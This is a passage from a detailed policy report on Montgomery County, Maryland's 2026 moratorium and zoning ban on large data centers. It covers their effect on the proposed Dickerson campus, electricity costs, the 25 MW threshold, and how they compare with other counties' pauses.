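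The Frederick permit allows the generators to run only in emergencies and for testing and maintenance. The operator cannot use them as its main power source or for demand response, in which large customers reduce their use of the grid when supplies are tight. Similar terms at Dickerson would keep normal running hours low. Neighbors would face the most exhaust during a long power failure, when most of the generators might run at once.

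According to the alliance, a George Mason University study found that a data center's diesel exhaust poses a greater health risk to its immediate neighbors than a nearby gas plant would. That comparison may not apply to Dickerson, where the nearest home would be almost half a mile away. The area's existing pollution is a better reason for caution, and the state could use an air-quality model to estimate the combined effect of that pollution and the campus's exhaust.

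The number of generators could still change. Thoms estimated that a backup cooling system with air-cooled chillers would need about 50 percent more backup electricity than a water-cooled one.

### Who would pay for the electricity?

Utility costs were the most common concern at a county forum on data centers in February 2026, according to *Summary* (Kogel-Smucker and Hartman-Espada, 2026), a memo by two members of the county executive's staff. Farmers were among those worried about rising bills.

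A large new customer can raise other people's bills even if it pays for all its own power. One way is through PJM's capacity auctions, in which power stations compete for payments to be available when demand is highest. The last station PJM needs sets the price for all the others, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing customers need 1,000 MW and the last station needed is priced at $100 per MW, so they pay $100,000. A new campus then adds 300 MW, and PJM needs a station priced at $150 per MW. The campus pays $45,000 for its own share, but the existing customers now pay $150,000. In reality, a single campus would have a much smaller effect, because PJM's peak demand is more than 150,000 MW. The effect grows when many data centers arrive faster than new power stations.

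Data centers can also raise electricity bills by requiring new high-voltage transmission lines. Utilities often spread the cost of these lines over customers in a wide area, including people who live far from the data centers. In 2024 the Montgomery Countryside Alliance cited a $627 million emergency transmission project for Virginia and said that many of the customers paying for it lived in Maryland.

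Atmosphere and Terra told the council in a July 17 letter, quoted by The Banner, that the project would pay more than $70 million for its substation and that "the future data center user will pay for all electricity the campus consumes".

The first promise covers the cost of connecting the campus, and the second covers the campus's own bill. Neither covers a rise in the capacity price for everyone else or the cost of strengthening lines elsewhere on the grid. Atmosphere has a somewhat better case on transmission, since Ferrel testified in 2024 that the site would need no new line. But power stations elsewhere would have to supply the campus, which could require upgrades far from Dickerson.

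Residents often cite the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, which represents households in utility cases. McDermott (2026), in *Testimony on ZTA 26-01 Data Center Commercial Uses*, told the council that the office blamed data centers for high bills. The alliance says the office warned that Marylanders face $2 billion in added costs from data centers in neighboring states, while the Action Network letter gives a projected increase of $1.6 billion. Neither gives a time period, so the totals are hard to convert into a monthly amount.

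Both figures concern data centers outside Maryland. They support the residents' view that data centers raise other people's bills, but they also suggest that keeping the campus out of Dickerson would do little to hold down bills if the developer built it across the river in Virginia, which is in the same power market. A pause in one county protects customers only if it reduces or delays total demand on PJM's grid.

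Speakers at the forum suggested that data centers should bring their own power generation, and the alliance complains that Atmosphere would bring none. According to *'Another piece of the puzzle'* (Barnes, 2026), Governor Wes Moore created a state task force in September to review projects of 25 MW or more, and one of its priorities is that data centers "pay their own way". The state can deal with this better than the county because its Public Service Commission oversees the utilities.

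### Jobs and tax revenue

The campus's 250 or so permanent jobs would come to less than one per megawatt. Construction would employ others for a limited time.

Tom Clark, political director of the electrical workers' union IBEW Local 26, argued that the county needs this work. In *Written Testimony Expedited Bill 19-26*, Clark (2026) compared data centers with railroads and highways and described jobs with health coverage and pensions, but he did not estimate how many there would be. Skeptics at the February forum had already argued that most data center jobs end with construction and that the permanent workforce is small and specialized. Both accounts can be true, and union electricians have good reason to value construction work.

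The tax argument is potentially stronger, but it lacks numbers. In *Testimony of the Greater Capital Area Association of REALTORS®* (2026), the trade group told the council that driving business away would leave residents with fewer services and higher tax bills. It cited the county's poor economic outlook and an earlier moratorium on housing development, which the council ended in 2020. The group blames that moratorium for worsening the housing shortage.

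At the forum, some residents cited Loudoun County, where data center revenue helps pay for schools. Others feared tax breaks, which they said had cost other places hundreds of millions of dollars. Loudoun is a poor guide to how much revenue five buildings would bring in. It has about 200 data centers and another 117 planned, according to the Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight's *Economic Impact Statement* (2026).

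In that statement, the office reviewed a January bill to create a task force and concluded only that the task force itself would have an insignificant direct effect on the economy. It did not estimate jobs or tax revenue from data centers. Krause complained in February that nobody seemed to have done a cost-benefit analysis, and Saville asked in June for a full fiscal analysis. When the council passed the moratorium in July, Councilmember Will Jawando listed tax rates among the questions it still had to work through.

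A useful estimate of the tax revenue would need the value of the buildings and equipment, how quickly the equipment loses value, the tax rates and any exemptions, and what else might happen on the land. Reusing an industrial site with power lines has advantages, and the campus would bring little traffic. Thoms argued that the site's size, industrial zoning and existing fiber connection would keep it attractive if Atmosphere left, and that the county might then get a more experienced developer. If he is right, a pause might only delay the tax revenue. But he offered no evidence that another company was interested, and a developer with other sites to choose from might not wait.

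### Supporters and opponents

Food & Water Watch's *MD Advocates, Residents Call for Data Center Moratorium at MoCo Town Hall* (2026) takes the broadest position, calling for a national moratorium, and says that more than 250 organizations have joined the group's call. It projects that cooling AI data centers could take 720 billion gallons of water a year by 2028. That national total doesn't help much in judging Dickerson, where the petition's average comes to about 25 million gallons a year. Food & Water Watch's *Advocates, Residents Packed Hearing to Support 2-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the group backed a two-year pause in the county.

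The Montgomery Countryside Alliance also wanted two years, but it presented the pause as time to write rules. In *Testimony*, Taylor (2026) listed subjects for study, from electricity bills to livestock, and asked the council to allow for finishing early if possible. Relations with the developer were poor by then. According to the alliance, McBride's June email told it to back down and alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was funding it. The alliance denied this, saying it relied on local donors.

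The Sugarloaf Citizens Association, which represents residents in the area, also welcomed the pause. Steven Findlay, a board member, told Barnes that his top question was about water. He also wanted to know how much power the campus would use and where that power would come from, and said neighbors were worried about noise and construction traffic.

Atmosphere, the electrical workers' union and the realtors opposed a moratorium. Atmosphere's lawyers called it unfair to a developer that had followed the county's existing rules. But Atmosphere and the realtors generally supported the January zoning measure, as did some critics of data centers. Olivia Burlingame, a resident who doubted that the county needed any new data centers, favored limiting them to industrial zones, according to WTOP's *‘Coming at us way too fast’* (2026). Much of the dispute was therefore about whether the county should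 stop issuing permits while it wrote the rules. Montgomery County Council's *Public Testimony* (2026) contains more than 200 written submissions, including testimony on the zoning measure from the Montgomery County Chamber of Commerce and the Maryland Tech Council.

People who attend hearings are not a random sample of residents, but a 2026 Gallup survey found that 71 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area. Barnes reports that opponents most often mentioned water, energy and the loss of farmland. These results suggest that the objections at Dickerson are common, but the survey was national, so it does not measure opinion in Montgomery County or attitudes to building on a former coal station site.

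## How did the county move from siting rules to an 18-month pause?

In January 2026 the council's leaders set out to write rules for building data centers, but by the end of July the council had voted to temporarily bar large ones. In between, two committees rejected a proposed study, two councilmembers introduced competing moratorium bills, the county executive ordered his own pause, and Democratic voters chose a nominee to succeed him.

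### The January zoning measure

Council President Natali Fani-González, Vice President Marilyn Balcombe and Councilmember Laurie-Anne Sayles introduced ZTA 26-01 on January 20. It would have defined data centers as a use separate from cable communications systems and allowed them only in the light, moderate and heavy industrial zones, as a conditional use.

In a letter the Montgomery County Council published with the measure, the sponsors wrote that some communities in the region had let the industry build wherever it wanted, while others had put up "insurmountable barriers". They rejected both approaches. They wanted the economic benefits of data centers and called the measure a first step that would be followed by rules on day-to-day operations.

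Most of the standards dealt with the site and the buildings. A data center next to a residential zone would have needed an extra 500 feet of setback, the distance between a building and the property line. The developer would have had to plant trees and shrubs as a screen, use lighting that disturbs wildlife less, and buy generators that met Tier 4, a strict federal emission standard for diesel engines. An acoustics engineer would have had to analyze every noise source and work out how to keep the total noise at the property line within the county's limits.

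Several standards required the developer to minimize harm "to the maximum extent practicable", a phrase that Atmosphere's lawyers considered too vague. Critics of data centers disliked it too. In a letter to the council, *Data centers, ZTA 26-01 and Bill 4-26* (2026), the Montgomery County Coalition to Protect Neighborhoods asked who would decide what was practicable, and whether it would be the applicant. The coalition called the measure a useful start but wanted the county to stop issuing permits until the rules were complete.

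Planning staff usually recommend specific changes to a zoning amendment, but this time they mostly offered alternatives for the Planning Board and the council to consider (Montgomery Planning, 2026).

### The rejected task force

Councilmember Evan Glass wanted to study data centers first. His Bill 4-26, also introduced on January 20, would have created a 15-member task force to examine their effects on the environment, energy demand and racial equity. According to the county's economic impact statement on the bill, the task force would have had 12 months from its first meeting to publish policy and zoning recommendations.

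On March 9, a joint meeting of the Economic Development Committee and the Transportation and Environment Committee voted 3-2 against the bill. The tally comes from MoCo Monitor's *Committee Votes 3-2 Against Data Center Task Force Bill* (2026), a post on a civic website that uses AI to summarize county emails, and the post does not name the members on each side. The zoning measure's three sponsors may have cast the votes against, since all three sat on the Economic Development Committee at least by July, but that is a guess.

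The Banner reported that some critics called the task force unnecessary because the public already had ways to comment, while others feared it would delay work on zoning. The first objection had some force, since the council had already asked the Montgomery County Office of Legislative Oversight for a report on data centers. The second looks weaker in hindsight because the council put the zoning measure on hold while it worked on the budget, and in July it chose a pause longer than the 12 months the task force would have had. But the task force could not have stopped anyone from getting a permit while it worked.

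### Tougher standards in April

On April 9 the three sponsors announced amendments to their zoning measure. They still argued that the county had to support data centers to thrive. Balcombe, Fani-Gonzalez and Sayles, in *ZTA 26-01*, a draft for discussion, proposed these changes:

- The rules would cover only data centers with an electricity demand above 20 MW.
- The 500-foot increase in setbacks would also apply next to schools and public parks.
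- Developers would have to submit engineers' plans for backup power and water use, and could not cool their computers with drinking water.
- Generators would have to meet the Tier 4 standards in effect on August 30, 2024, even if the federal government later weakened them.
- The rules would apply to any data center that did not yet have a building permit.

The Banner reported that the sponsors also promised to require plans for 100 percent clean energy. The draft has no such requirement, so it may be an earlier or later version of the package.

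Some changes loosened the rules. The 20 MW threshold would have excluded smaller data centers from the new rules, and the draft limited a ban on chain-link fencing to fences visible from a public road. The building permit provision mattered most for Dickerson. Atmosphere had no building permit, so its 2024 conditional use approval would not have exempted it from the new standards. The ban on using drinking water would have made little difference, because Atmosphere already planned to use river water.

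In a July post, Mo-Co Alliance put the land that the measure would have opened to data centers at 2,000 acres. A month earlier, Fani-González had said that planners found only one or two places where a hyperscale data center could meet the amended standards, according to a summary of her statement in MoCo Monitor (2026). Both could be right, because much of the land in an industrial zone may be in small parcels or too close to homes.

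### Two moratorium bills

A pause had been under discussion for several months when the council received its first moratorium bill. In February, Elrich said that he was inclined to support one but could not impose it without the council. The Montgomery Countryside Alliance wrote to him that he could, noting that the executives of Frederick and Prince George's counties had issued temporary holds. In March, Councilmember Will Jawando called for a two-year moratorium.

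Glass introduced the first bill, Expedited Bill 19-26, on May 5. Jawando followed a week later with Expedited Bill 24-26. The table compares both bills with the order Elrich eventually issued.

| | Glass's Bill 19-26, as introduced | Jawando's Bill 24-26 | Elrich's executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 5 | May 12 | June 12 |
| Length | Six months | Two years | Six months, or less if the council adopts permanent zoning rules |
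| What the permitting department could not do | Accept, review or issue building or grading permits | Issue building permits | Accept, process or consider permit applications |
| Cosponsor | None | Kristin Mink | Not applicable |
| Dickerson | Disputed | Covered | Covered |

Glass's bill proposed a shorter pause but would have stopped projects at an earlier stage. Under Jawando's two-year pause, a developer could apparently still have filed an application and had the department review it, but the department could not have issued the building permit.

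Jawando wanted time to pass laws on clean energy, noise and taxes. Gannon (2026), in *Testimony of the Montgomery County Civic Federation*, argued in more detail for a two-year pause. Her federation, an umbrella group for neighborhood associations, thought six months was too short to write technical standards and consult residents. She also pointed out that the council could not simply order data centers to pay for electric grid upgrades, because state and federal regulators have a say in how utilities divide those costs. This is a good reason for a longer pause, although even two years might not be enough if the regulators did not act.

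### Did Glass's bill exempt Dickerson?

Reports from May differed on how certain it was that the pause would cover the Dickerson campus. *"The urgency is real"*, a Bethesda Magazine report that Evan Glass reposted on his website, described a pause on data center development "including a project in Dickerson" and named the campus as a driving force behind the bill. The Banner reported more cautiously that the bill would apply only to new permits and "could impact" Dickerson.

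Jawando's side gave a different account in June. A press release from him and Mink described their bill as the only moratorium proposal that would cover the campus, according to MoCo Monitor's *Council Hearing Set on Two-Year Data Center Permit Moratorium* (2026). Gannon, who supported Jawando's bill, testified that Glass's bill "carves out an exception for the Dickerson site".

Neither account quotes a clause exempting the project. Glass's bill may have exempted projects that already had a conditional use, as Dickerson did. Or his critics may have meant that the pause would not affect the project in practice. Atmosphere still needed a new decision from the hearing examiner and approval of its site plans, so a six-month pause on building permits could have ended before it was ready to apply for one. Gannon's complaint that the project was "already proceeding" through planning review fits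 the second explanation. But a written exemption remains possible, because her wording was specific and Jawando and Mink had reason to know what the rival bill said.

The disagreement had faded by July 22, when the Economic Development Committee backed a longer version of Glass's bill. The local news outlet MyMCMedia reported in *Data center delays proposed by council* that Jawando praised the result for postponing the Dickerson project.

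### The executive order

On June 12 Elrich ordered an immediate pause on data center permits, though he had said in February that he could not impose one alone. The permitting department could no longer accept applications for new data centers or process those it already had. The order covered projects that developers had already proposed, including Dickerson, according to FOX 5 DC's *Montgomery County pausing data center permits for 6 months*. The Planning Board could keep reviewing plans.

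Elrich told reporters that the order was "not a ban on data centers" nor a judgment on any one project, according to The Banner. He wanted the county to have clear rules before applications reached the permitting stage.

Elrich had earlier doubted his own authority, and in July Atmosphere appealed, arguing that he had overstepped it. The order would expire in December, when a new executive was due to take office, and could end sooner if the council adopted permanent zoning rules, according to MoCo Monitor's *Elrich Signs Executive Order Pausing Data Center Permits* (2026).

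Fani-González welcomed the order because it gave the council time to finish the zoning measure. At that point she still intended to decide where data centers could go. Balcombe, whose district includes Dickerson, said she knew from years of work on the proposal how complicated the restrictions were, and that they kept changing with the technology and new studies, MyMCMedia reported.

### The June 16 hearing

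Four days after Elrich's order, the council held a public hearing on both moratorium bills. Speakers included Terra's Jeffrey Ferrel and Angela Franco, president of the county's Chamber of Commerce, according to WTOP News' *Delay, ban or welcome data centers* (2026).

Business groups wanted the council to return to zoning. In *Expedited Bill 24-26, Buildings* (2026), the Montgomery County Chamber of Commerce opposed the two-year pause and repeated its support for ZTA 26-01. GCAAR (2026), the realtors' trade group, called moratoriums a last resort. It argued that, with the budget finished, the council should take up the zoning measure and vote it down if it was not ready.

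Gannon asked for more than either moratorium bill offered. She wanted the council to ask the planning department to stop considering the Dickerson application, and future standards to address the combined effect of several data centers. She said someone was already marketing a large private parcel in Germantown as a possible data center site. If so, the county needed general rules regardless of what happened at Dickerson.

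The Montgomery Countryside Alliance (2026) proposed that supporters of the two bills merge them in committee into one bill with clear deliverables. The council ended up close to this, with one bill and a pause between the lengths in the two originals.

### Was the timing political?

Glass, Jawando and a third councilmember, Andrew Friedson, were competing in the June 23 Democratic primary for county executive. Clark, the electrical workers' political director, told the council that Glass's bill had "primary day, June 23rd, written all over it". He said it was either a late attempt to win votes or the work of a sponsor who had not been following current events.

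Glass's record doesn't fit this well. He proposed his task force bill five months before the primary, when few of his colleagues were interested. Neither that bill nor his moratorium bill had a cosponsor.

He made a similar charge against his colleagues, telling The Banner on the day Elrich signed the order that they had had an "11th-hour conversion" and that "strange things happen 11 days before an election." Elrich had endorsed Jawando. The day before the signing, Montgomery County (2026) announced that Jawando and Mink would join Elrich for it. The announcement did not mention Glass, who had introduced a pause of the same length. Glass attended but did not speak.

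The primary probably affected when officials acted and who shared the credit. It does not explain the whole shift, because the council voted five weeks after Jawando won the nomination, and Glass and Friedson, who had lost, voted for both measures.

### The sponsors turn to a ban

In mid-June, the zoning measure's sponsors still planned to start committee work on siting standards in July. They changed course on July 15. In their memo to the council, Fani-González and colleagues explained that "extensive discussion and public input" had convinced them the county needed more time to write safeguards for hyperscale data centers.

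They proposed that the council pass its own moratorium, even though Elrich's order was in force, and replace the contents of ZTA 26-01 with an amendment that defined hyperscale data centers and prohibited them in every zone. The amendment would serve as a "bridge," giving everyone some certainty about the rules until the council adopted a comprehensive zoning measure.

The terms of Elrich's order suggest another reason. If the council had adopted permanent siting rules in July, the pause could have ended early and developers could have applied for permits again. A temporary moratorium passed as a law avoided this and would remain in force after Elrich left office. This reason is an inference, as the sponsors did not give it in their memo.

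Mo-Co Alliance credited its supporters' calls, emails and testimony for the change. The sponsors' reference to public input supports this, though an advocacy group has an interest in claiming credit. Other governments were also pausing data center development. Prince George's County passed a two-year pause on July 7, according to WTOP News' *Prince George’s Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026), and New York adopted the first statewide moratorium in mid-July.

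The change removed the option business groups had preferred. ZTA 26-01 kept its number but now did the opposite of what its sponsors had intended in January.

### The committee votes of July 22

Two committees met on July 22, and each voted on a different measure. Food & Water Watch's *Montgomery County, MD Committees Advance 18-Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that both advanced the moratorium, but only the Economic Development Committee voted on it.

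A July notice from Montgomery County Council (2026) lists the committee's four members as Fani-González (chair), Balcombe, Glass and Sayles. The council's staff report included an amendment extending the pause in Glass's bill from six months to 18, while Jawando's bill remained at two years. MyMCMedia reported that the committee voted unanimously for 18 months, which would be 4-0 if every member was present.

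The fullest account of their reasons is Citizen Portal's *Council settles on 18-month moratorium as compromise* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting that misspells some members' names. According to the summary, several members found six months too short and two years too long. Balcombe called 18 months a good compromise that left time to consult residents, review water and energy use, and coordinate with the state. Glass also supported it, although his own bill had proposed a six-month pause.

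Jawando attended as a guest and accepted a shorter pause than he had proposed. The Banner quoted him telling the committee that the shorter pause would "allow the time and space" to work through the issues with the community. It also reported that eight councilmembers had indicated support for 18 months, two more than the bill needed to pass.

The state's calendar helps explain the length of the pause. Maryland's legislature meets from January to April, and councilmembers were waiting for a state study of how data centers affect nearby communities. A six-month pause beginning in late July would have ended in January 2027, just as the legislature returned. An 18-month pause covers the whole 2027 session and leaves the council most of that year to write its own rules.

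The Planning, Housing and Parks Committee advanced the zoning ban that afternoon. The Banner and MyMCMedia reported the result but not the vote count. Fani-González wrote in her newsletter that the two measures would give the council time to consider "appropriate guardrails for large data centers" in collaboration with the state.

### The council vote of July 28

The full council passed both measures 11–0 on July 28. The threshold had risen from 20 MW in the sponsors' spring draft to 25 MW. A few dozen residents with signs opposing data centers cheered when the moratorium passed.

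Councilmembers who had disagreed for months about how long to wait gave much the same reason for waiting. "We don't want to be first; we want to be right," Jawando said, according to The Banner. Fani-González hoped that state and county studies already underway would help the council make better decisions. Councilmember Dawn Luedtke said the council would not shut down existing data centers. The real problem, she said, was that the county already had data centers but had never defined them in its code.

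McBride, Atmosphere's chief executive, said he was disappointed and called the Dickerson campus a "unique redevelopment opportunity". Food & Water Watch applauded the vote, but advocates also wanted rules for data centers under 25 MW, which the moratorium does not cover, according to the group's *Montgomery County, MD Unanimously Passes 18-Month Moratorium on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026).

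## What do the moratorium and the zoning ban forbid?

The moratorium stops the county from processing permits for large data centers, and the zoning ban removes the right to use land for them. Nobody can build a large data center in the county until the moratorium ends and the council amends the zoning ordinance.

| | The moratorium (Expedited Bill 19-26) | The zoning ban (Ordinance 20-35) |
|---|---|---|
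| What it stops | Processing and approval of permits for large data centers | Use of land for large data centers, in every zone |
| Who must apply it | The Department of Permitting Services | Everyone who applies the zoning ordinance, including the Planning Board, the hearing examiner and the permitting department |
| Start | When the county executive signed it, or on the 11th day if he did not act | August 17, 2026 |
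| End | Early 2028 | No date set |
| Exemptions | Existing data centers and projects that already have building permits | None reported, though councilmembers said existing data centers could stay open |
| Who can lift it early | The council, by passing another bill, which the executive can veto | The council, by passing another zoning text amendment, which the executive cannot veto |

When Glass introduced the bill in May, the council's agenda, published by the local news site The MoCo Show, described a pause on permits from the permitting department. The Planning Board and the hearing examiner do not issue those permits, so the moratorium alone would let them keep reviewing projects. The zoning ban does affect their reviews because they must apply the zoning ordinance, and this is a problem for Atmosphere's pending petition.

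S&P Global (2026) reports that the moratorium applies to any project that has not received a building permit. A developer may therefore have a conditional use approval, and even approved site plans, and still have to wait.

### What counts as a large data center?

The definition that the council adopted, as quoted in the Banner, covers "a building or group of buildings" that houses computers, servers, storage or network equipment for handling digital data, if the total demand is at least 25 MW. Several parts of the definition are open to interpretation.

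The words "group of buildings" prevent a developer from avoiding the rules by splitting a large project into smaller buildings. But the definition does not specify what makes buildings a group. They might need to share an owner, a lot, a substation or just a location. The five buildings at Dickerson would meet any of these tests, since one company would build them together on one site with one substation.

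The 25 MW threshold applies to the total demand of the buildings, so a data center with 20 MW of computers and 6 MW of cooling equipment exceeds it. Read literally, the definition could also include a research campus that draws 25 MW in total and has a server room in one building. The council probably did not intend this, because "used to house" computers most naturally describes a building's main purpose. But the definition omits the exemption that planning staff had recommended for server rooms of this kind.

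The definition covers a data center that "has or is projected to have" the required demand, so it includes planned buildings as well as operating ones. It does not specify who makes the projection, or for what date. A developer might put up a building with room for 40 MW of equipment and sign a first tenant that needs only 20 MW. If the county accepted 20 MW as the projected demand, the project would avoid both measures. It would be safer to use the load the building is designed for, or the amount the developer has asked the utility to supply.

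Frederick County has partly addressed this problem. Its executive ordered developers to register their projected energy use with the state's Public Service Commission before they advance through county review, according to *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development* (Gibson, 2026). Officials can then compare the registered figure with what the developer tells the county.

### What is a monthly demand of 25 MW?

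"Aggregate monthly electricity demand" is the hardest phrase to interpret. Megawatts measure a rate, while a building's monthly electricity use is normally given in megawatt-hours. One megawatt-hour is what a 1 MW load uses in an hour. Neither the definition nor the news coverage of the vote explains how to turn a rate into a monthly figure, and there are at least three ways to do it.

The county could use the highest demand during the month. Utilities often bill large customers partly this way, measuring the average load over short intervals and charging for the highest average. "Aggregate" would then mean the combined demand of all the buildings or meters on the site.

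The county could instead use the average over the whole month. An average of 25 MW over 30 days comes to 18,000 megawatt-hours. A data center that reaches 28 MW on the hottest afternoon in July but averages 22 MW for the month would be a large data center only if the county uses the peak.

The last possibility is that the drafters meant 25 megawatt-hours a month. That is an average of about 35 kilowatts, roughly what 30 American homes use, so the rule would cover many office computer rooms. This reading is very unlikely because councilmembers said repeatedly that they were regulating hyperscale data centers.

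The peak is the most sensible choice, because it is what the grid has to be able to supply and what "demand" usually means on a commercial electricity bill. It would also match the governor's September order, which Barnes reports applies to projects that expect a "peak demand" of 25 MW or more. The council could remove the doubt by writing "peak demand" as well.

The wording matters for data centers of about 20 to 35 MW, where a developer has the most reason to argue about the method. The Dickerson campus would be far above the threshold under any interpretation.

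### Three examples

A single building with a peak demand of 24 MW is below the threshold, so neither measure applies to it. It would also be exempt from the state's new review. The sponsors' April draft set the threshold at 20 MW, so the building would have had to meet all the siting standards under that draft. The definition does not prevent a developer from building another 24 MW data center a few miles away, unless the county treats the two as a group.

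Two 15 MW buildings on one campus draw 30 MW together, so the moratorium and the zoning ban both apply, even though each building would be exempt on its own. If the developer announces both buildings at the start, the county should refuse both because their projected demand is 30 MW. If the developer applies for one without mentioning a second, the first could go ahead, but the county would then have to refuse the second because it would take the group over 25 MW.

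It is less clear whether an existing data center can expand. According to Montgomery Community Media's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months*, Luedtke said the moratorium does not affect existing data centers. Her assurance was that the council would not shut them down, which does not mean they may expand. If the owner of a 20 MW data center wanted to add a wing that would bring it to 30 MW, the enlarged data center would meet the definition. The permitting department should therefore refuse a permit for the wing, though the original building could keep running.

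The owner might also reach 30 MW without adding floor space, by replacing old servers with ones that draw more power. If that work needed no permit, the moratorium would not stop it. The zoning ban might, because it governs how people use land as well as what they build. But to enforce the ban, the county would have to learn of the increase and then order an operating business to cut its load, which seems unlikely after Luedtke's assurance.

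Other Maryland counties have addressed expansion explicitly. Anne Arundel's moratorium exempts the expansion of existing facilities (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*). Howard County Council's Bill 31-2026 allows both minor changes to development plans that the county has already approved and administrative approvals for existing buildings. Montgomery's council could add a similar clause, perhaps with a limit on how much a data center may grow.

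### Which rules apply below 25 MW?

The zoning ordinance doesn't define smaller data centers or set specific standards for them, which is roughly how it treated all data centers before July. The January zoning measure included setbacks, noise studies and generator standards, but these never took effect because the sponsors replaced the whole text with the ban.

The permitting department judges which listed use data centers resemble. Until June, it classed them as a cable communications system. Sabbakhan then decided that data centers, as the executive order defined them, matched no listed use, and that the department would refuse permit applications for them while the order was in effect.

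The refusal therefore has a time limit, which may already have passed. The Banner reported that the council's moratorium would supplant Elrich's order. If the order still applies to smaller data centers, it expires in December 2026. Sabbakhan's conclusion about listed uses has no expiry date, but a new director could reverse it.

If the June conclusion stands and applies to smaller data centers, no zone allows them, and the county in effect bans data centers of every size. If the department returns to the cable classification, a developer could apply to build a 24 MW data center next to houses, and the hearing examiner would judge it by the general standards for conditional uses. A developer could also argue that the council did not mean to ban smaller data centers, since it prohibited only large ones. That argument has some merit, but the council never chose a category for the smaller ones.

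Food & Water Watch's complaint that the moratorium leaves out these smaller data centers is fair. A 24 MW data center is a big industrial user of electricity. It would need about nine generators like the large ones in Frederick to back up its full load. Neighbors would have much the same worries about noise and exhaust as they would near a larger one, but on a smaller scale.

The smallest data centers should arguably be exempt, because a hospital or laboratory may need a computer room and a freeze on every server would be hard to justify. The planners suggested separate rules for small, medium and large data centers, which would deal with this better than a single 25 MW threshold.

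Howard County closed the gap by providing in its bill that data centers "shall not be considered under any other approved use" during its own pause. A similar provision would have prevented Montgomery's permitting department from treating a smaller data center as a cable system.

### When do the measures end?

The published accounts give no date for Elrich's signature on the moratorium. Mo-Co Alliance told supporters that an expedited bill takes effect as soon as the full council passes it, but The Banner reported that the bill needed the executive's signature first, which fits the county's rules better. The effective dates under the two accounts differ by at most 11 days. Barnes described the county as in the middle of the pause at the end of September.

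The moratorium ends automatically after eighteen months, in late January or February 2028, depending on the exact start. Montgomery Community Media gives the end as early 2028.

The zoning ban has no end date. Nature Forward gives the ban's effective date as August 17, 2026, and calls it indefinite, while S&P Global calls it temporary. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the council has said that it intends to replace the ban but has set no deadline for doing so.

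The zoning ban keeps large data centers illegal until six councilmembers vote to allow them somewhere. A moratorium alone would let developers apply for permits again in early 2028, even if the council had written no rules by then. Under the ban, delay therefore favors opponents of the Dickerson campus.

If the council instead finished its permanent zoning rules in the spring of 2027, the ban would end but the moratorium would continue for most of another year. Developers could then seek planning approvals under the new rules, but the permitting department could not process their permits. To let construction start sooner, the council would have to pass another bill shortening the moratorium.

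### How do other counties' pauses compare?

Montgomery was one of several Maryland counties to pause data centers in 2026.

| County | Form | Length | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | County law and zoning ordinance | 18 months for permits; no end date for the ban | Applies at 25 MW and above |
| Prince George's | Council resolution | Two years, or until the council passes new rules | Pauses early planning approvals; accounts differ on permits |
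| Frederick | Executive order | Through December 31, 2026 | Also covers applications for substations |
| Anne Arundel | Council moratorium | 15 months from September 2026 | Exempts expansion of existing facilities |
| Baltimore County | Council moratorium | One-year extension passed in September 2026 | Continues an earlier pause |
| Howard | County law | Until November 2, 2027 | Creates a task force to study data centers |

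The Baltimore County entry comes from *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* (Bansil, 2026), and Howard's end date comes from The Banner. Washington County also approved a one-year pause in June.

Prince George's County's two-year moratorium is six months longer than Montgomery's, but it may forbid less. In July, Inside Climate News' *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development* called it the longest in the state. The resolution covers subdivision plans as well as building and grading permits, according to the June 29 agenda, Prince George's County Council's *Meeting* (2026), but the Banner's report on the July 7 vote describes it as stopping only the planning department's work. The county executive, Aisha Braveboy, had separately paused permits until September 30.

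Nature Forward reads the adopted resolution the same way, and argues that it would not stop a data center project at the former Landover Mall. That project already had a subdivision plan approved in 2024 and did not need a detailed site plan, so only a pause on permits could hold it up. Since two accounts from after the vote agree on this reading, the council may have dropped the permit clause that was in the June agenda version. Montgomery's moratorium applies at the permit stage, so it stops even projects that already have their earlier approvals.

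Frederick's pause is the shortest of these. County Executive Jessica Fitzwater ordered it after Maryland's Supreme Court ruled that a zoning measure restricting data centers to one part of the county could not go on the fall ballot. The order gives the state time to finish its study of data centers. Frederick already has a designated area for the industry, while Montgomery has not yet decided whether to create one.

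Anne Arundel came closest to Montgomery's approach, but its council chose a moratorium over an outright ban. The council also considered a separate zoning bill for data storage centers. Anne Arundel County Council's *Bill No. 63-26* (2026) lists a second public hearing on October 5, after the council amended the text.

Local data center moratoriums had become common across the country by the summer. S&P Global cites a report from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, that identified 54 of them. The report came out on July 29, the day after Montgomery's vote, so the count may not include the county. At least 15 states had also considered a statewide moratorium, including Maryland, where the bill stalled in a House of Delegates committee in February.

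## Can the Dickerson project still go ahead?

Atmosphere cannot build the Dickerson campus while the July measures are in force. It could build later if the council adopts permanent rules that allow a large data center on the site. A court could also exempt the project, but that is unlikely because Maryland law protects a developer from new zoning rules only after it has a permit and has visibly started work.

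### What Atmosphere has and what it still needs

Atmosphere's strongest asset is the conditional use that the hearing examiner approved in November 2024. Terra obtained it as the landowner, but a conditional use normally stays with the land, so Atmosphere would benefit from it after buying the 110 acres.

The approval alone does not allow construction. Byrne required a major modification for any change to the site drawing, so Atmosphere needs its pending amendment. She also required Terra to record plats, the official maps of the lots, before anyone could get a building permit.

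Terra must also have the data center land removed from an older approval before the county issues any building permit. The coal station operated under a special exception, the county's former name for a conditional use, and that exception still covers the land. In its May petition, Atmosphere DC Dickerson Property Owner said only that Terra "has or will submit" the removal request.

| Step | Position at Dickerson | Effect of the moratorium | Effect of the zoning ban |
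|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 conditional use | Terra has it | None directly | Prevents anyone from using it for a large data center, unless a court finds a protected right |
| Amendment for the five-building plan | Pending | None directly | The hearing examiner must apply the ban |
| Change to the coal station's special exception | Terra's responsibility | None directly | Probably none |
| Detailed site plans | Still need county approval | None directly | Reviewers must apply the ban |
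| State water permits | Pending in mid-2026 | None | None |
| Building permits | Atmosphere has none | The permitting department cannot process them until early 2028 | The department must refuse them |

State agencies can keep reviewing permits during the county's moratorium. The Maryland Department of the Environment scheduled a virtual hearing on the Dickerson discharge permit for August 5, eight days after the council's vote, according to Mo-Co Alliance. Atmosphere could therefore get state permits while it waits, but they would be of little use without county approval.

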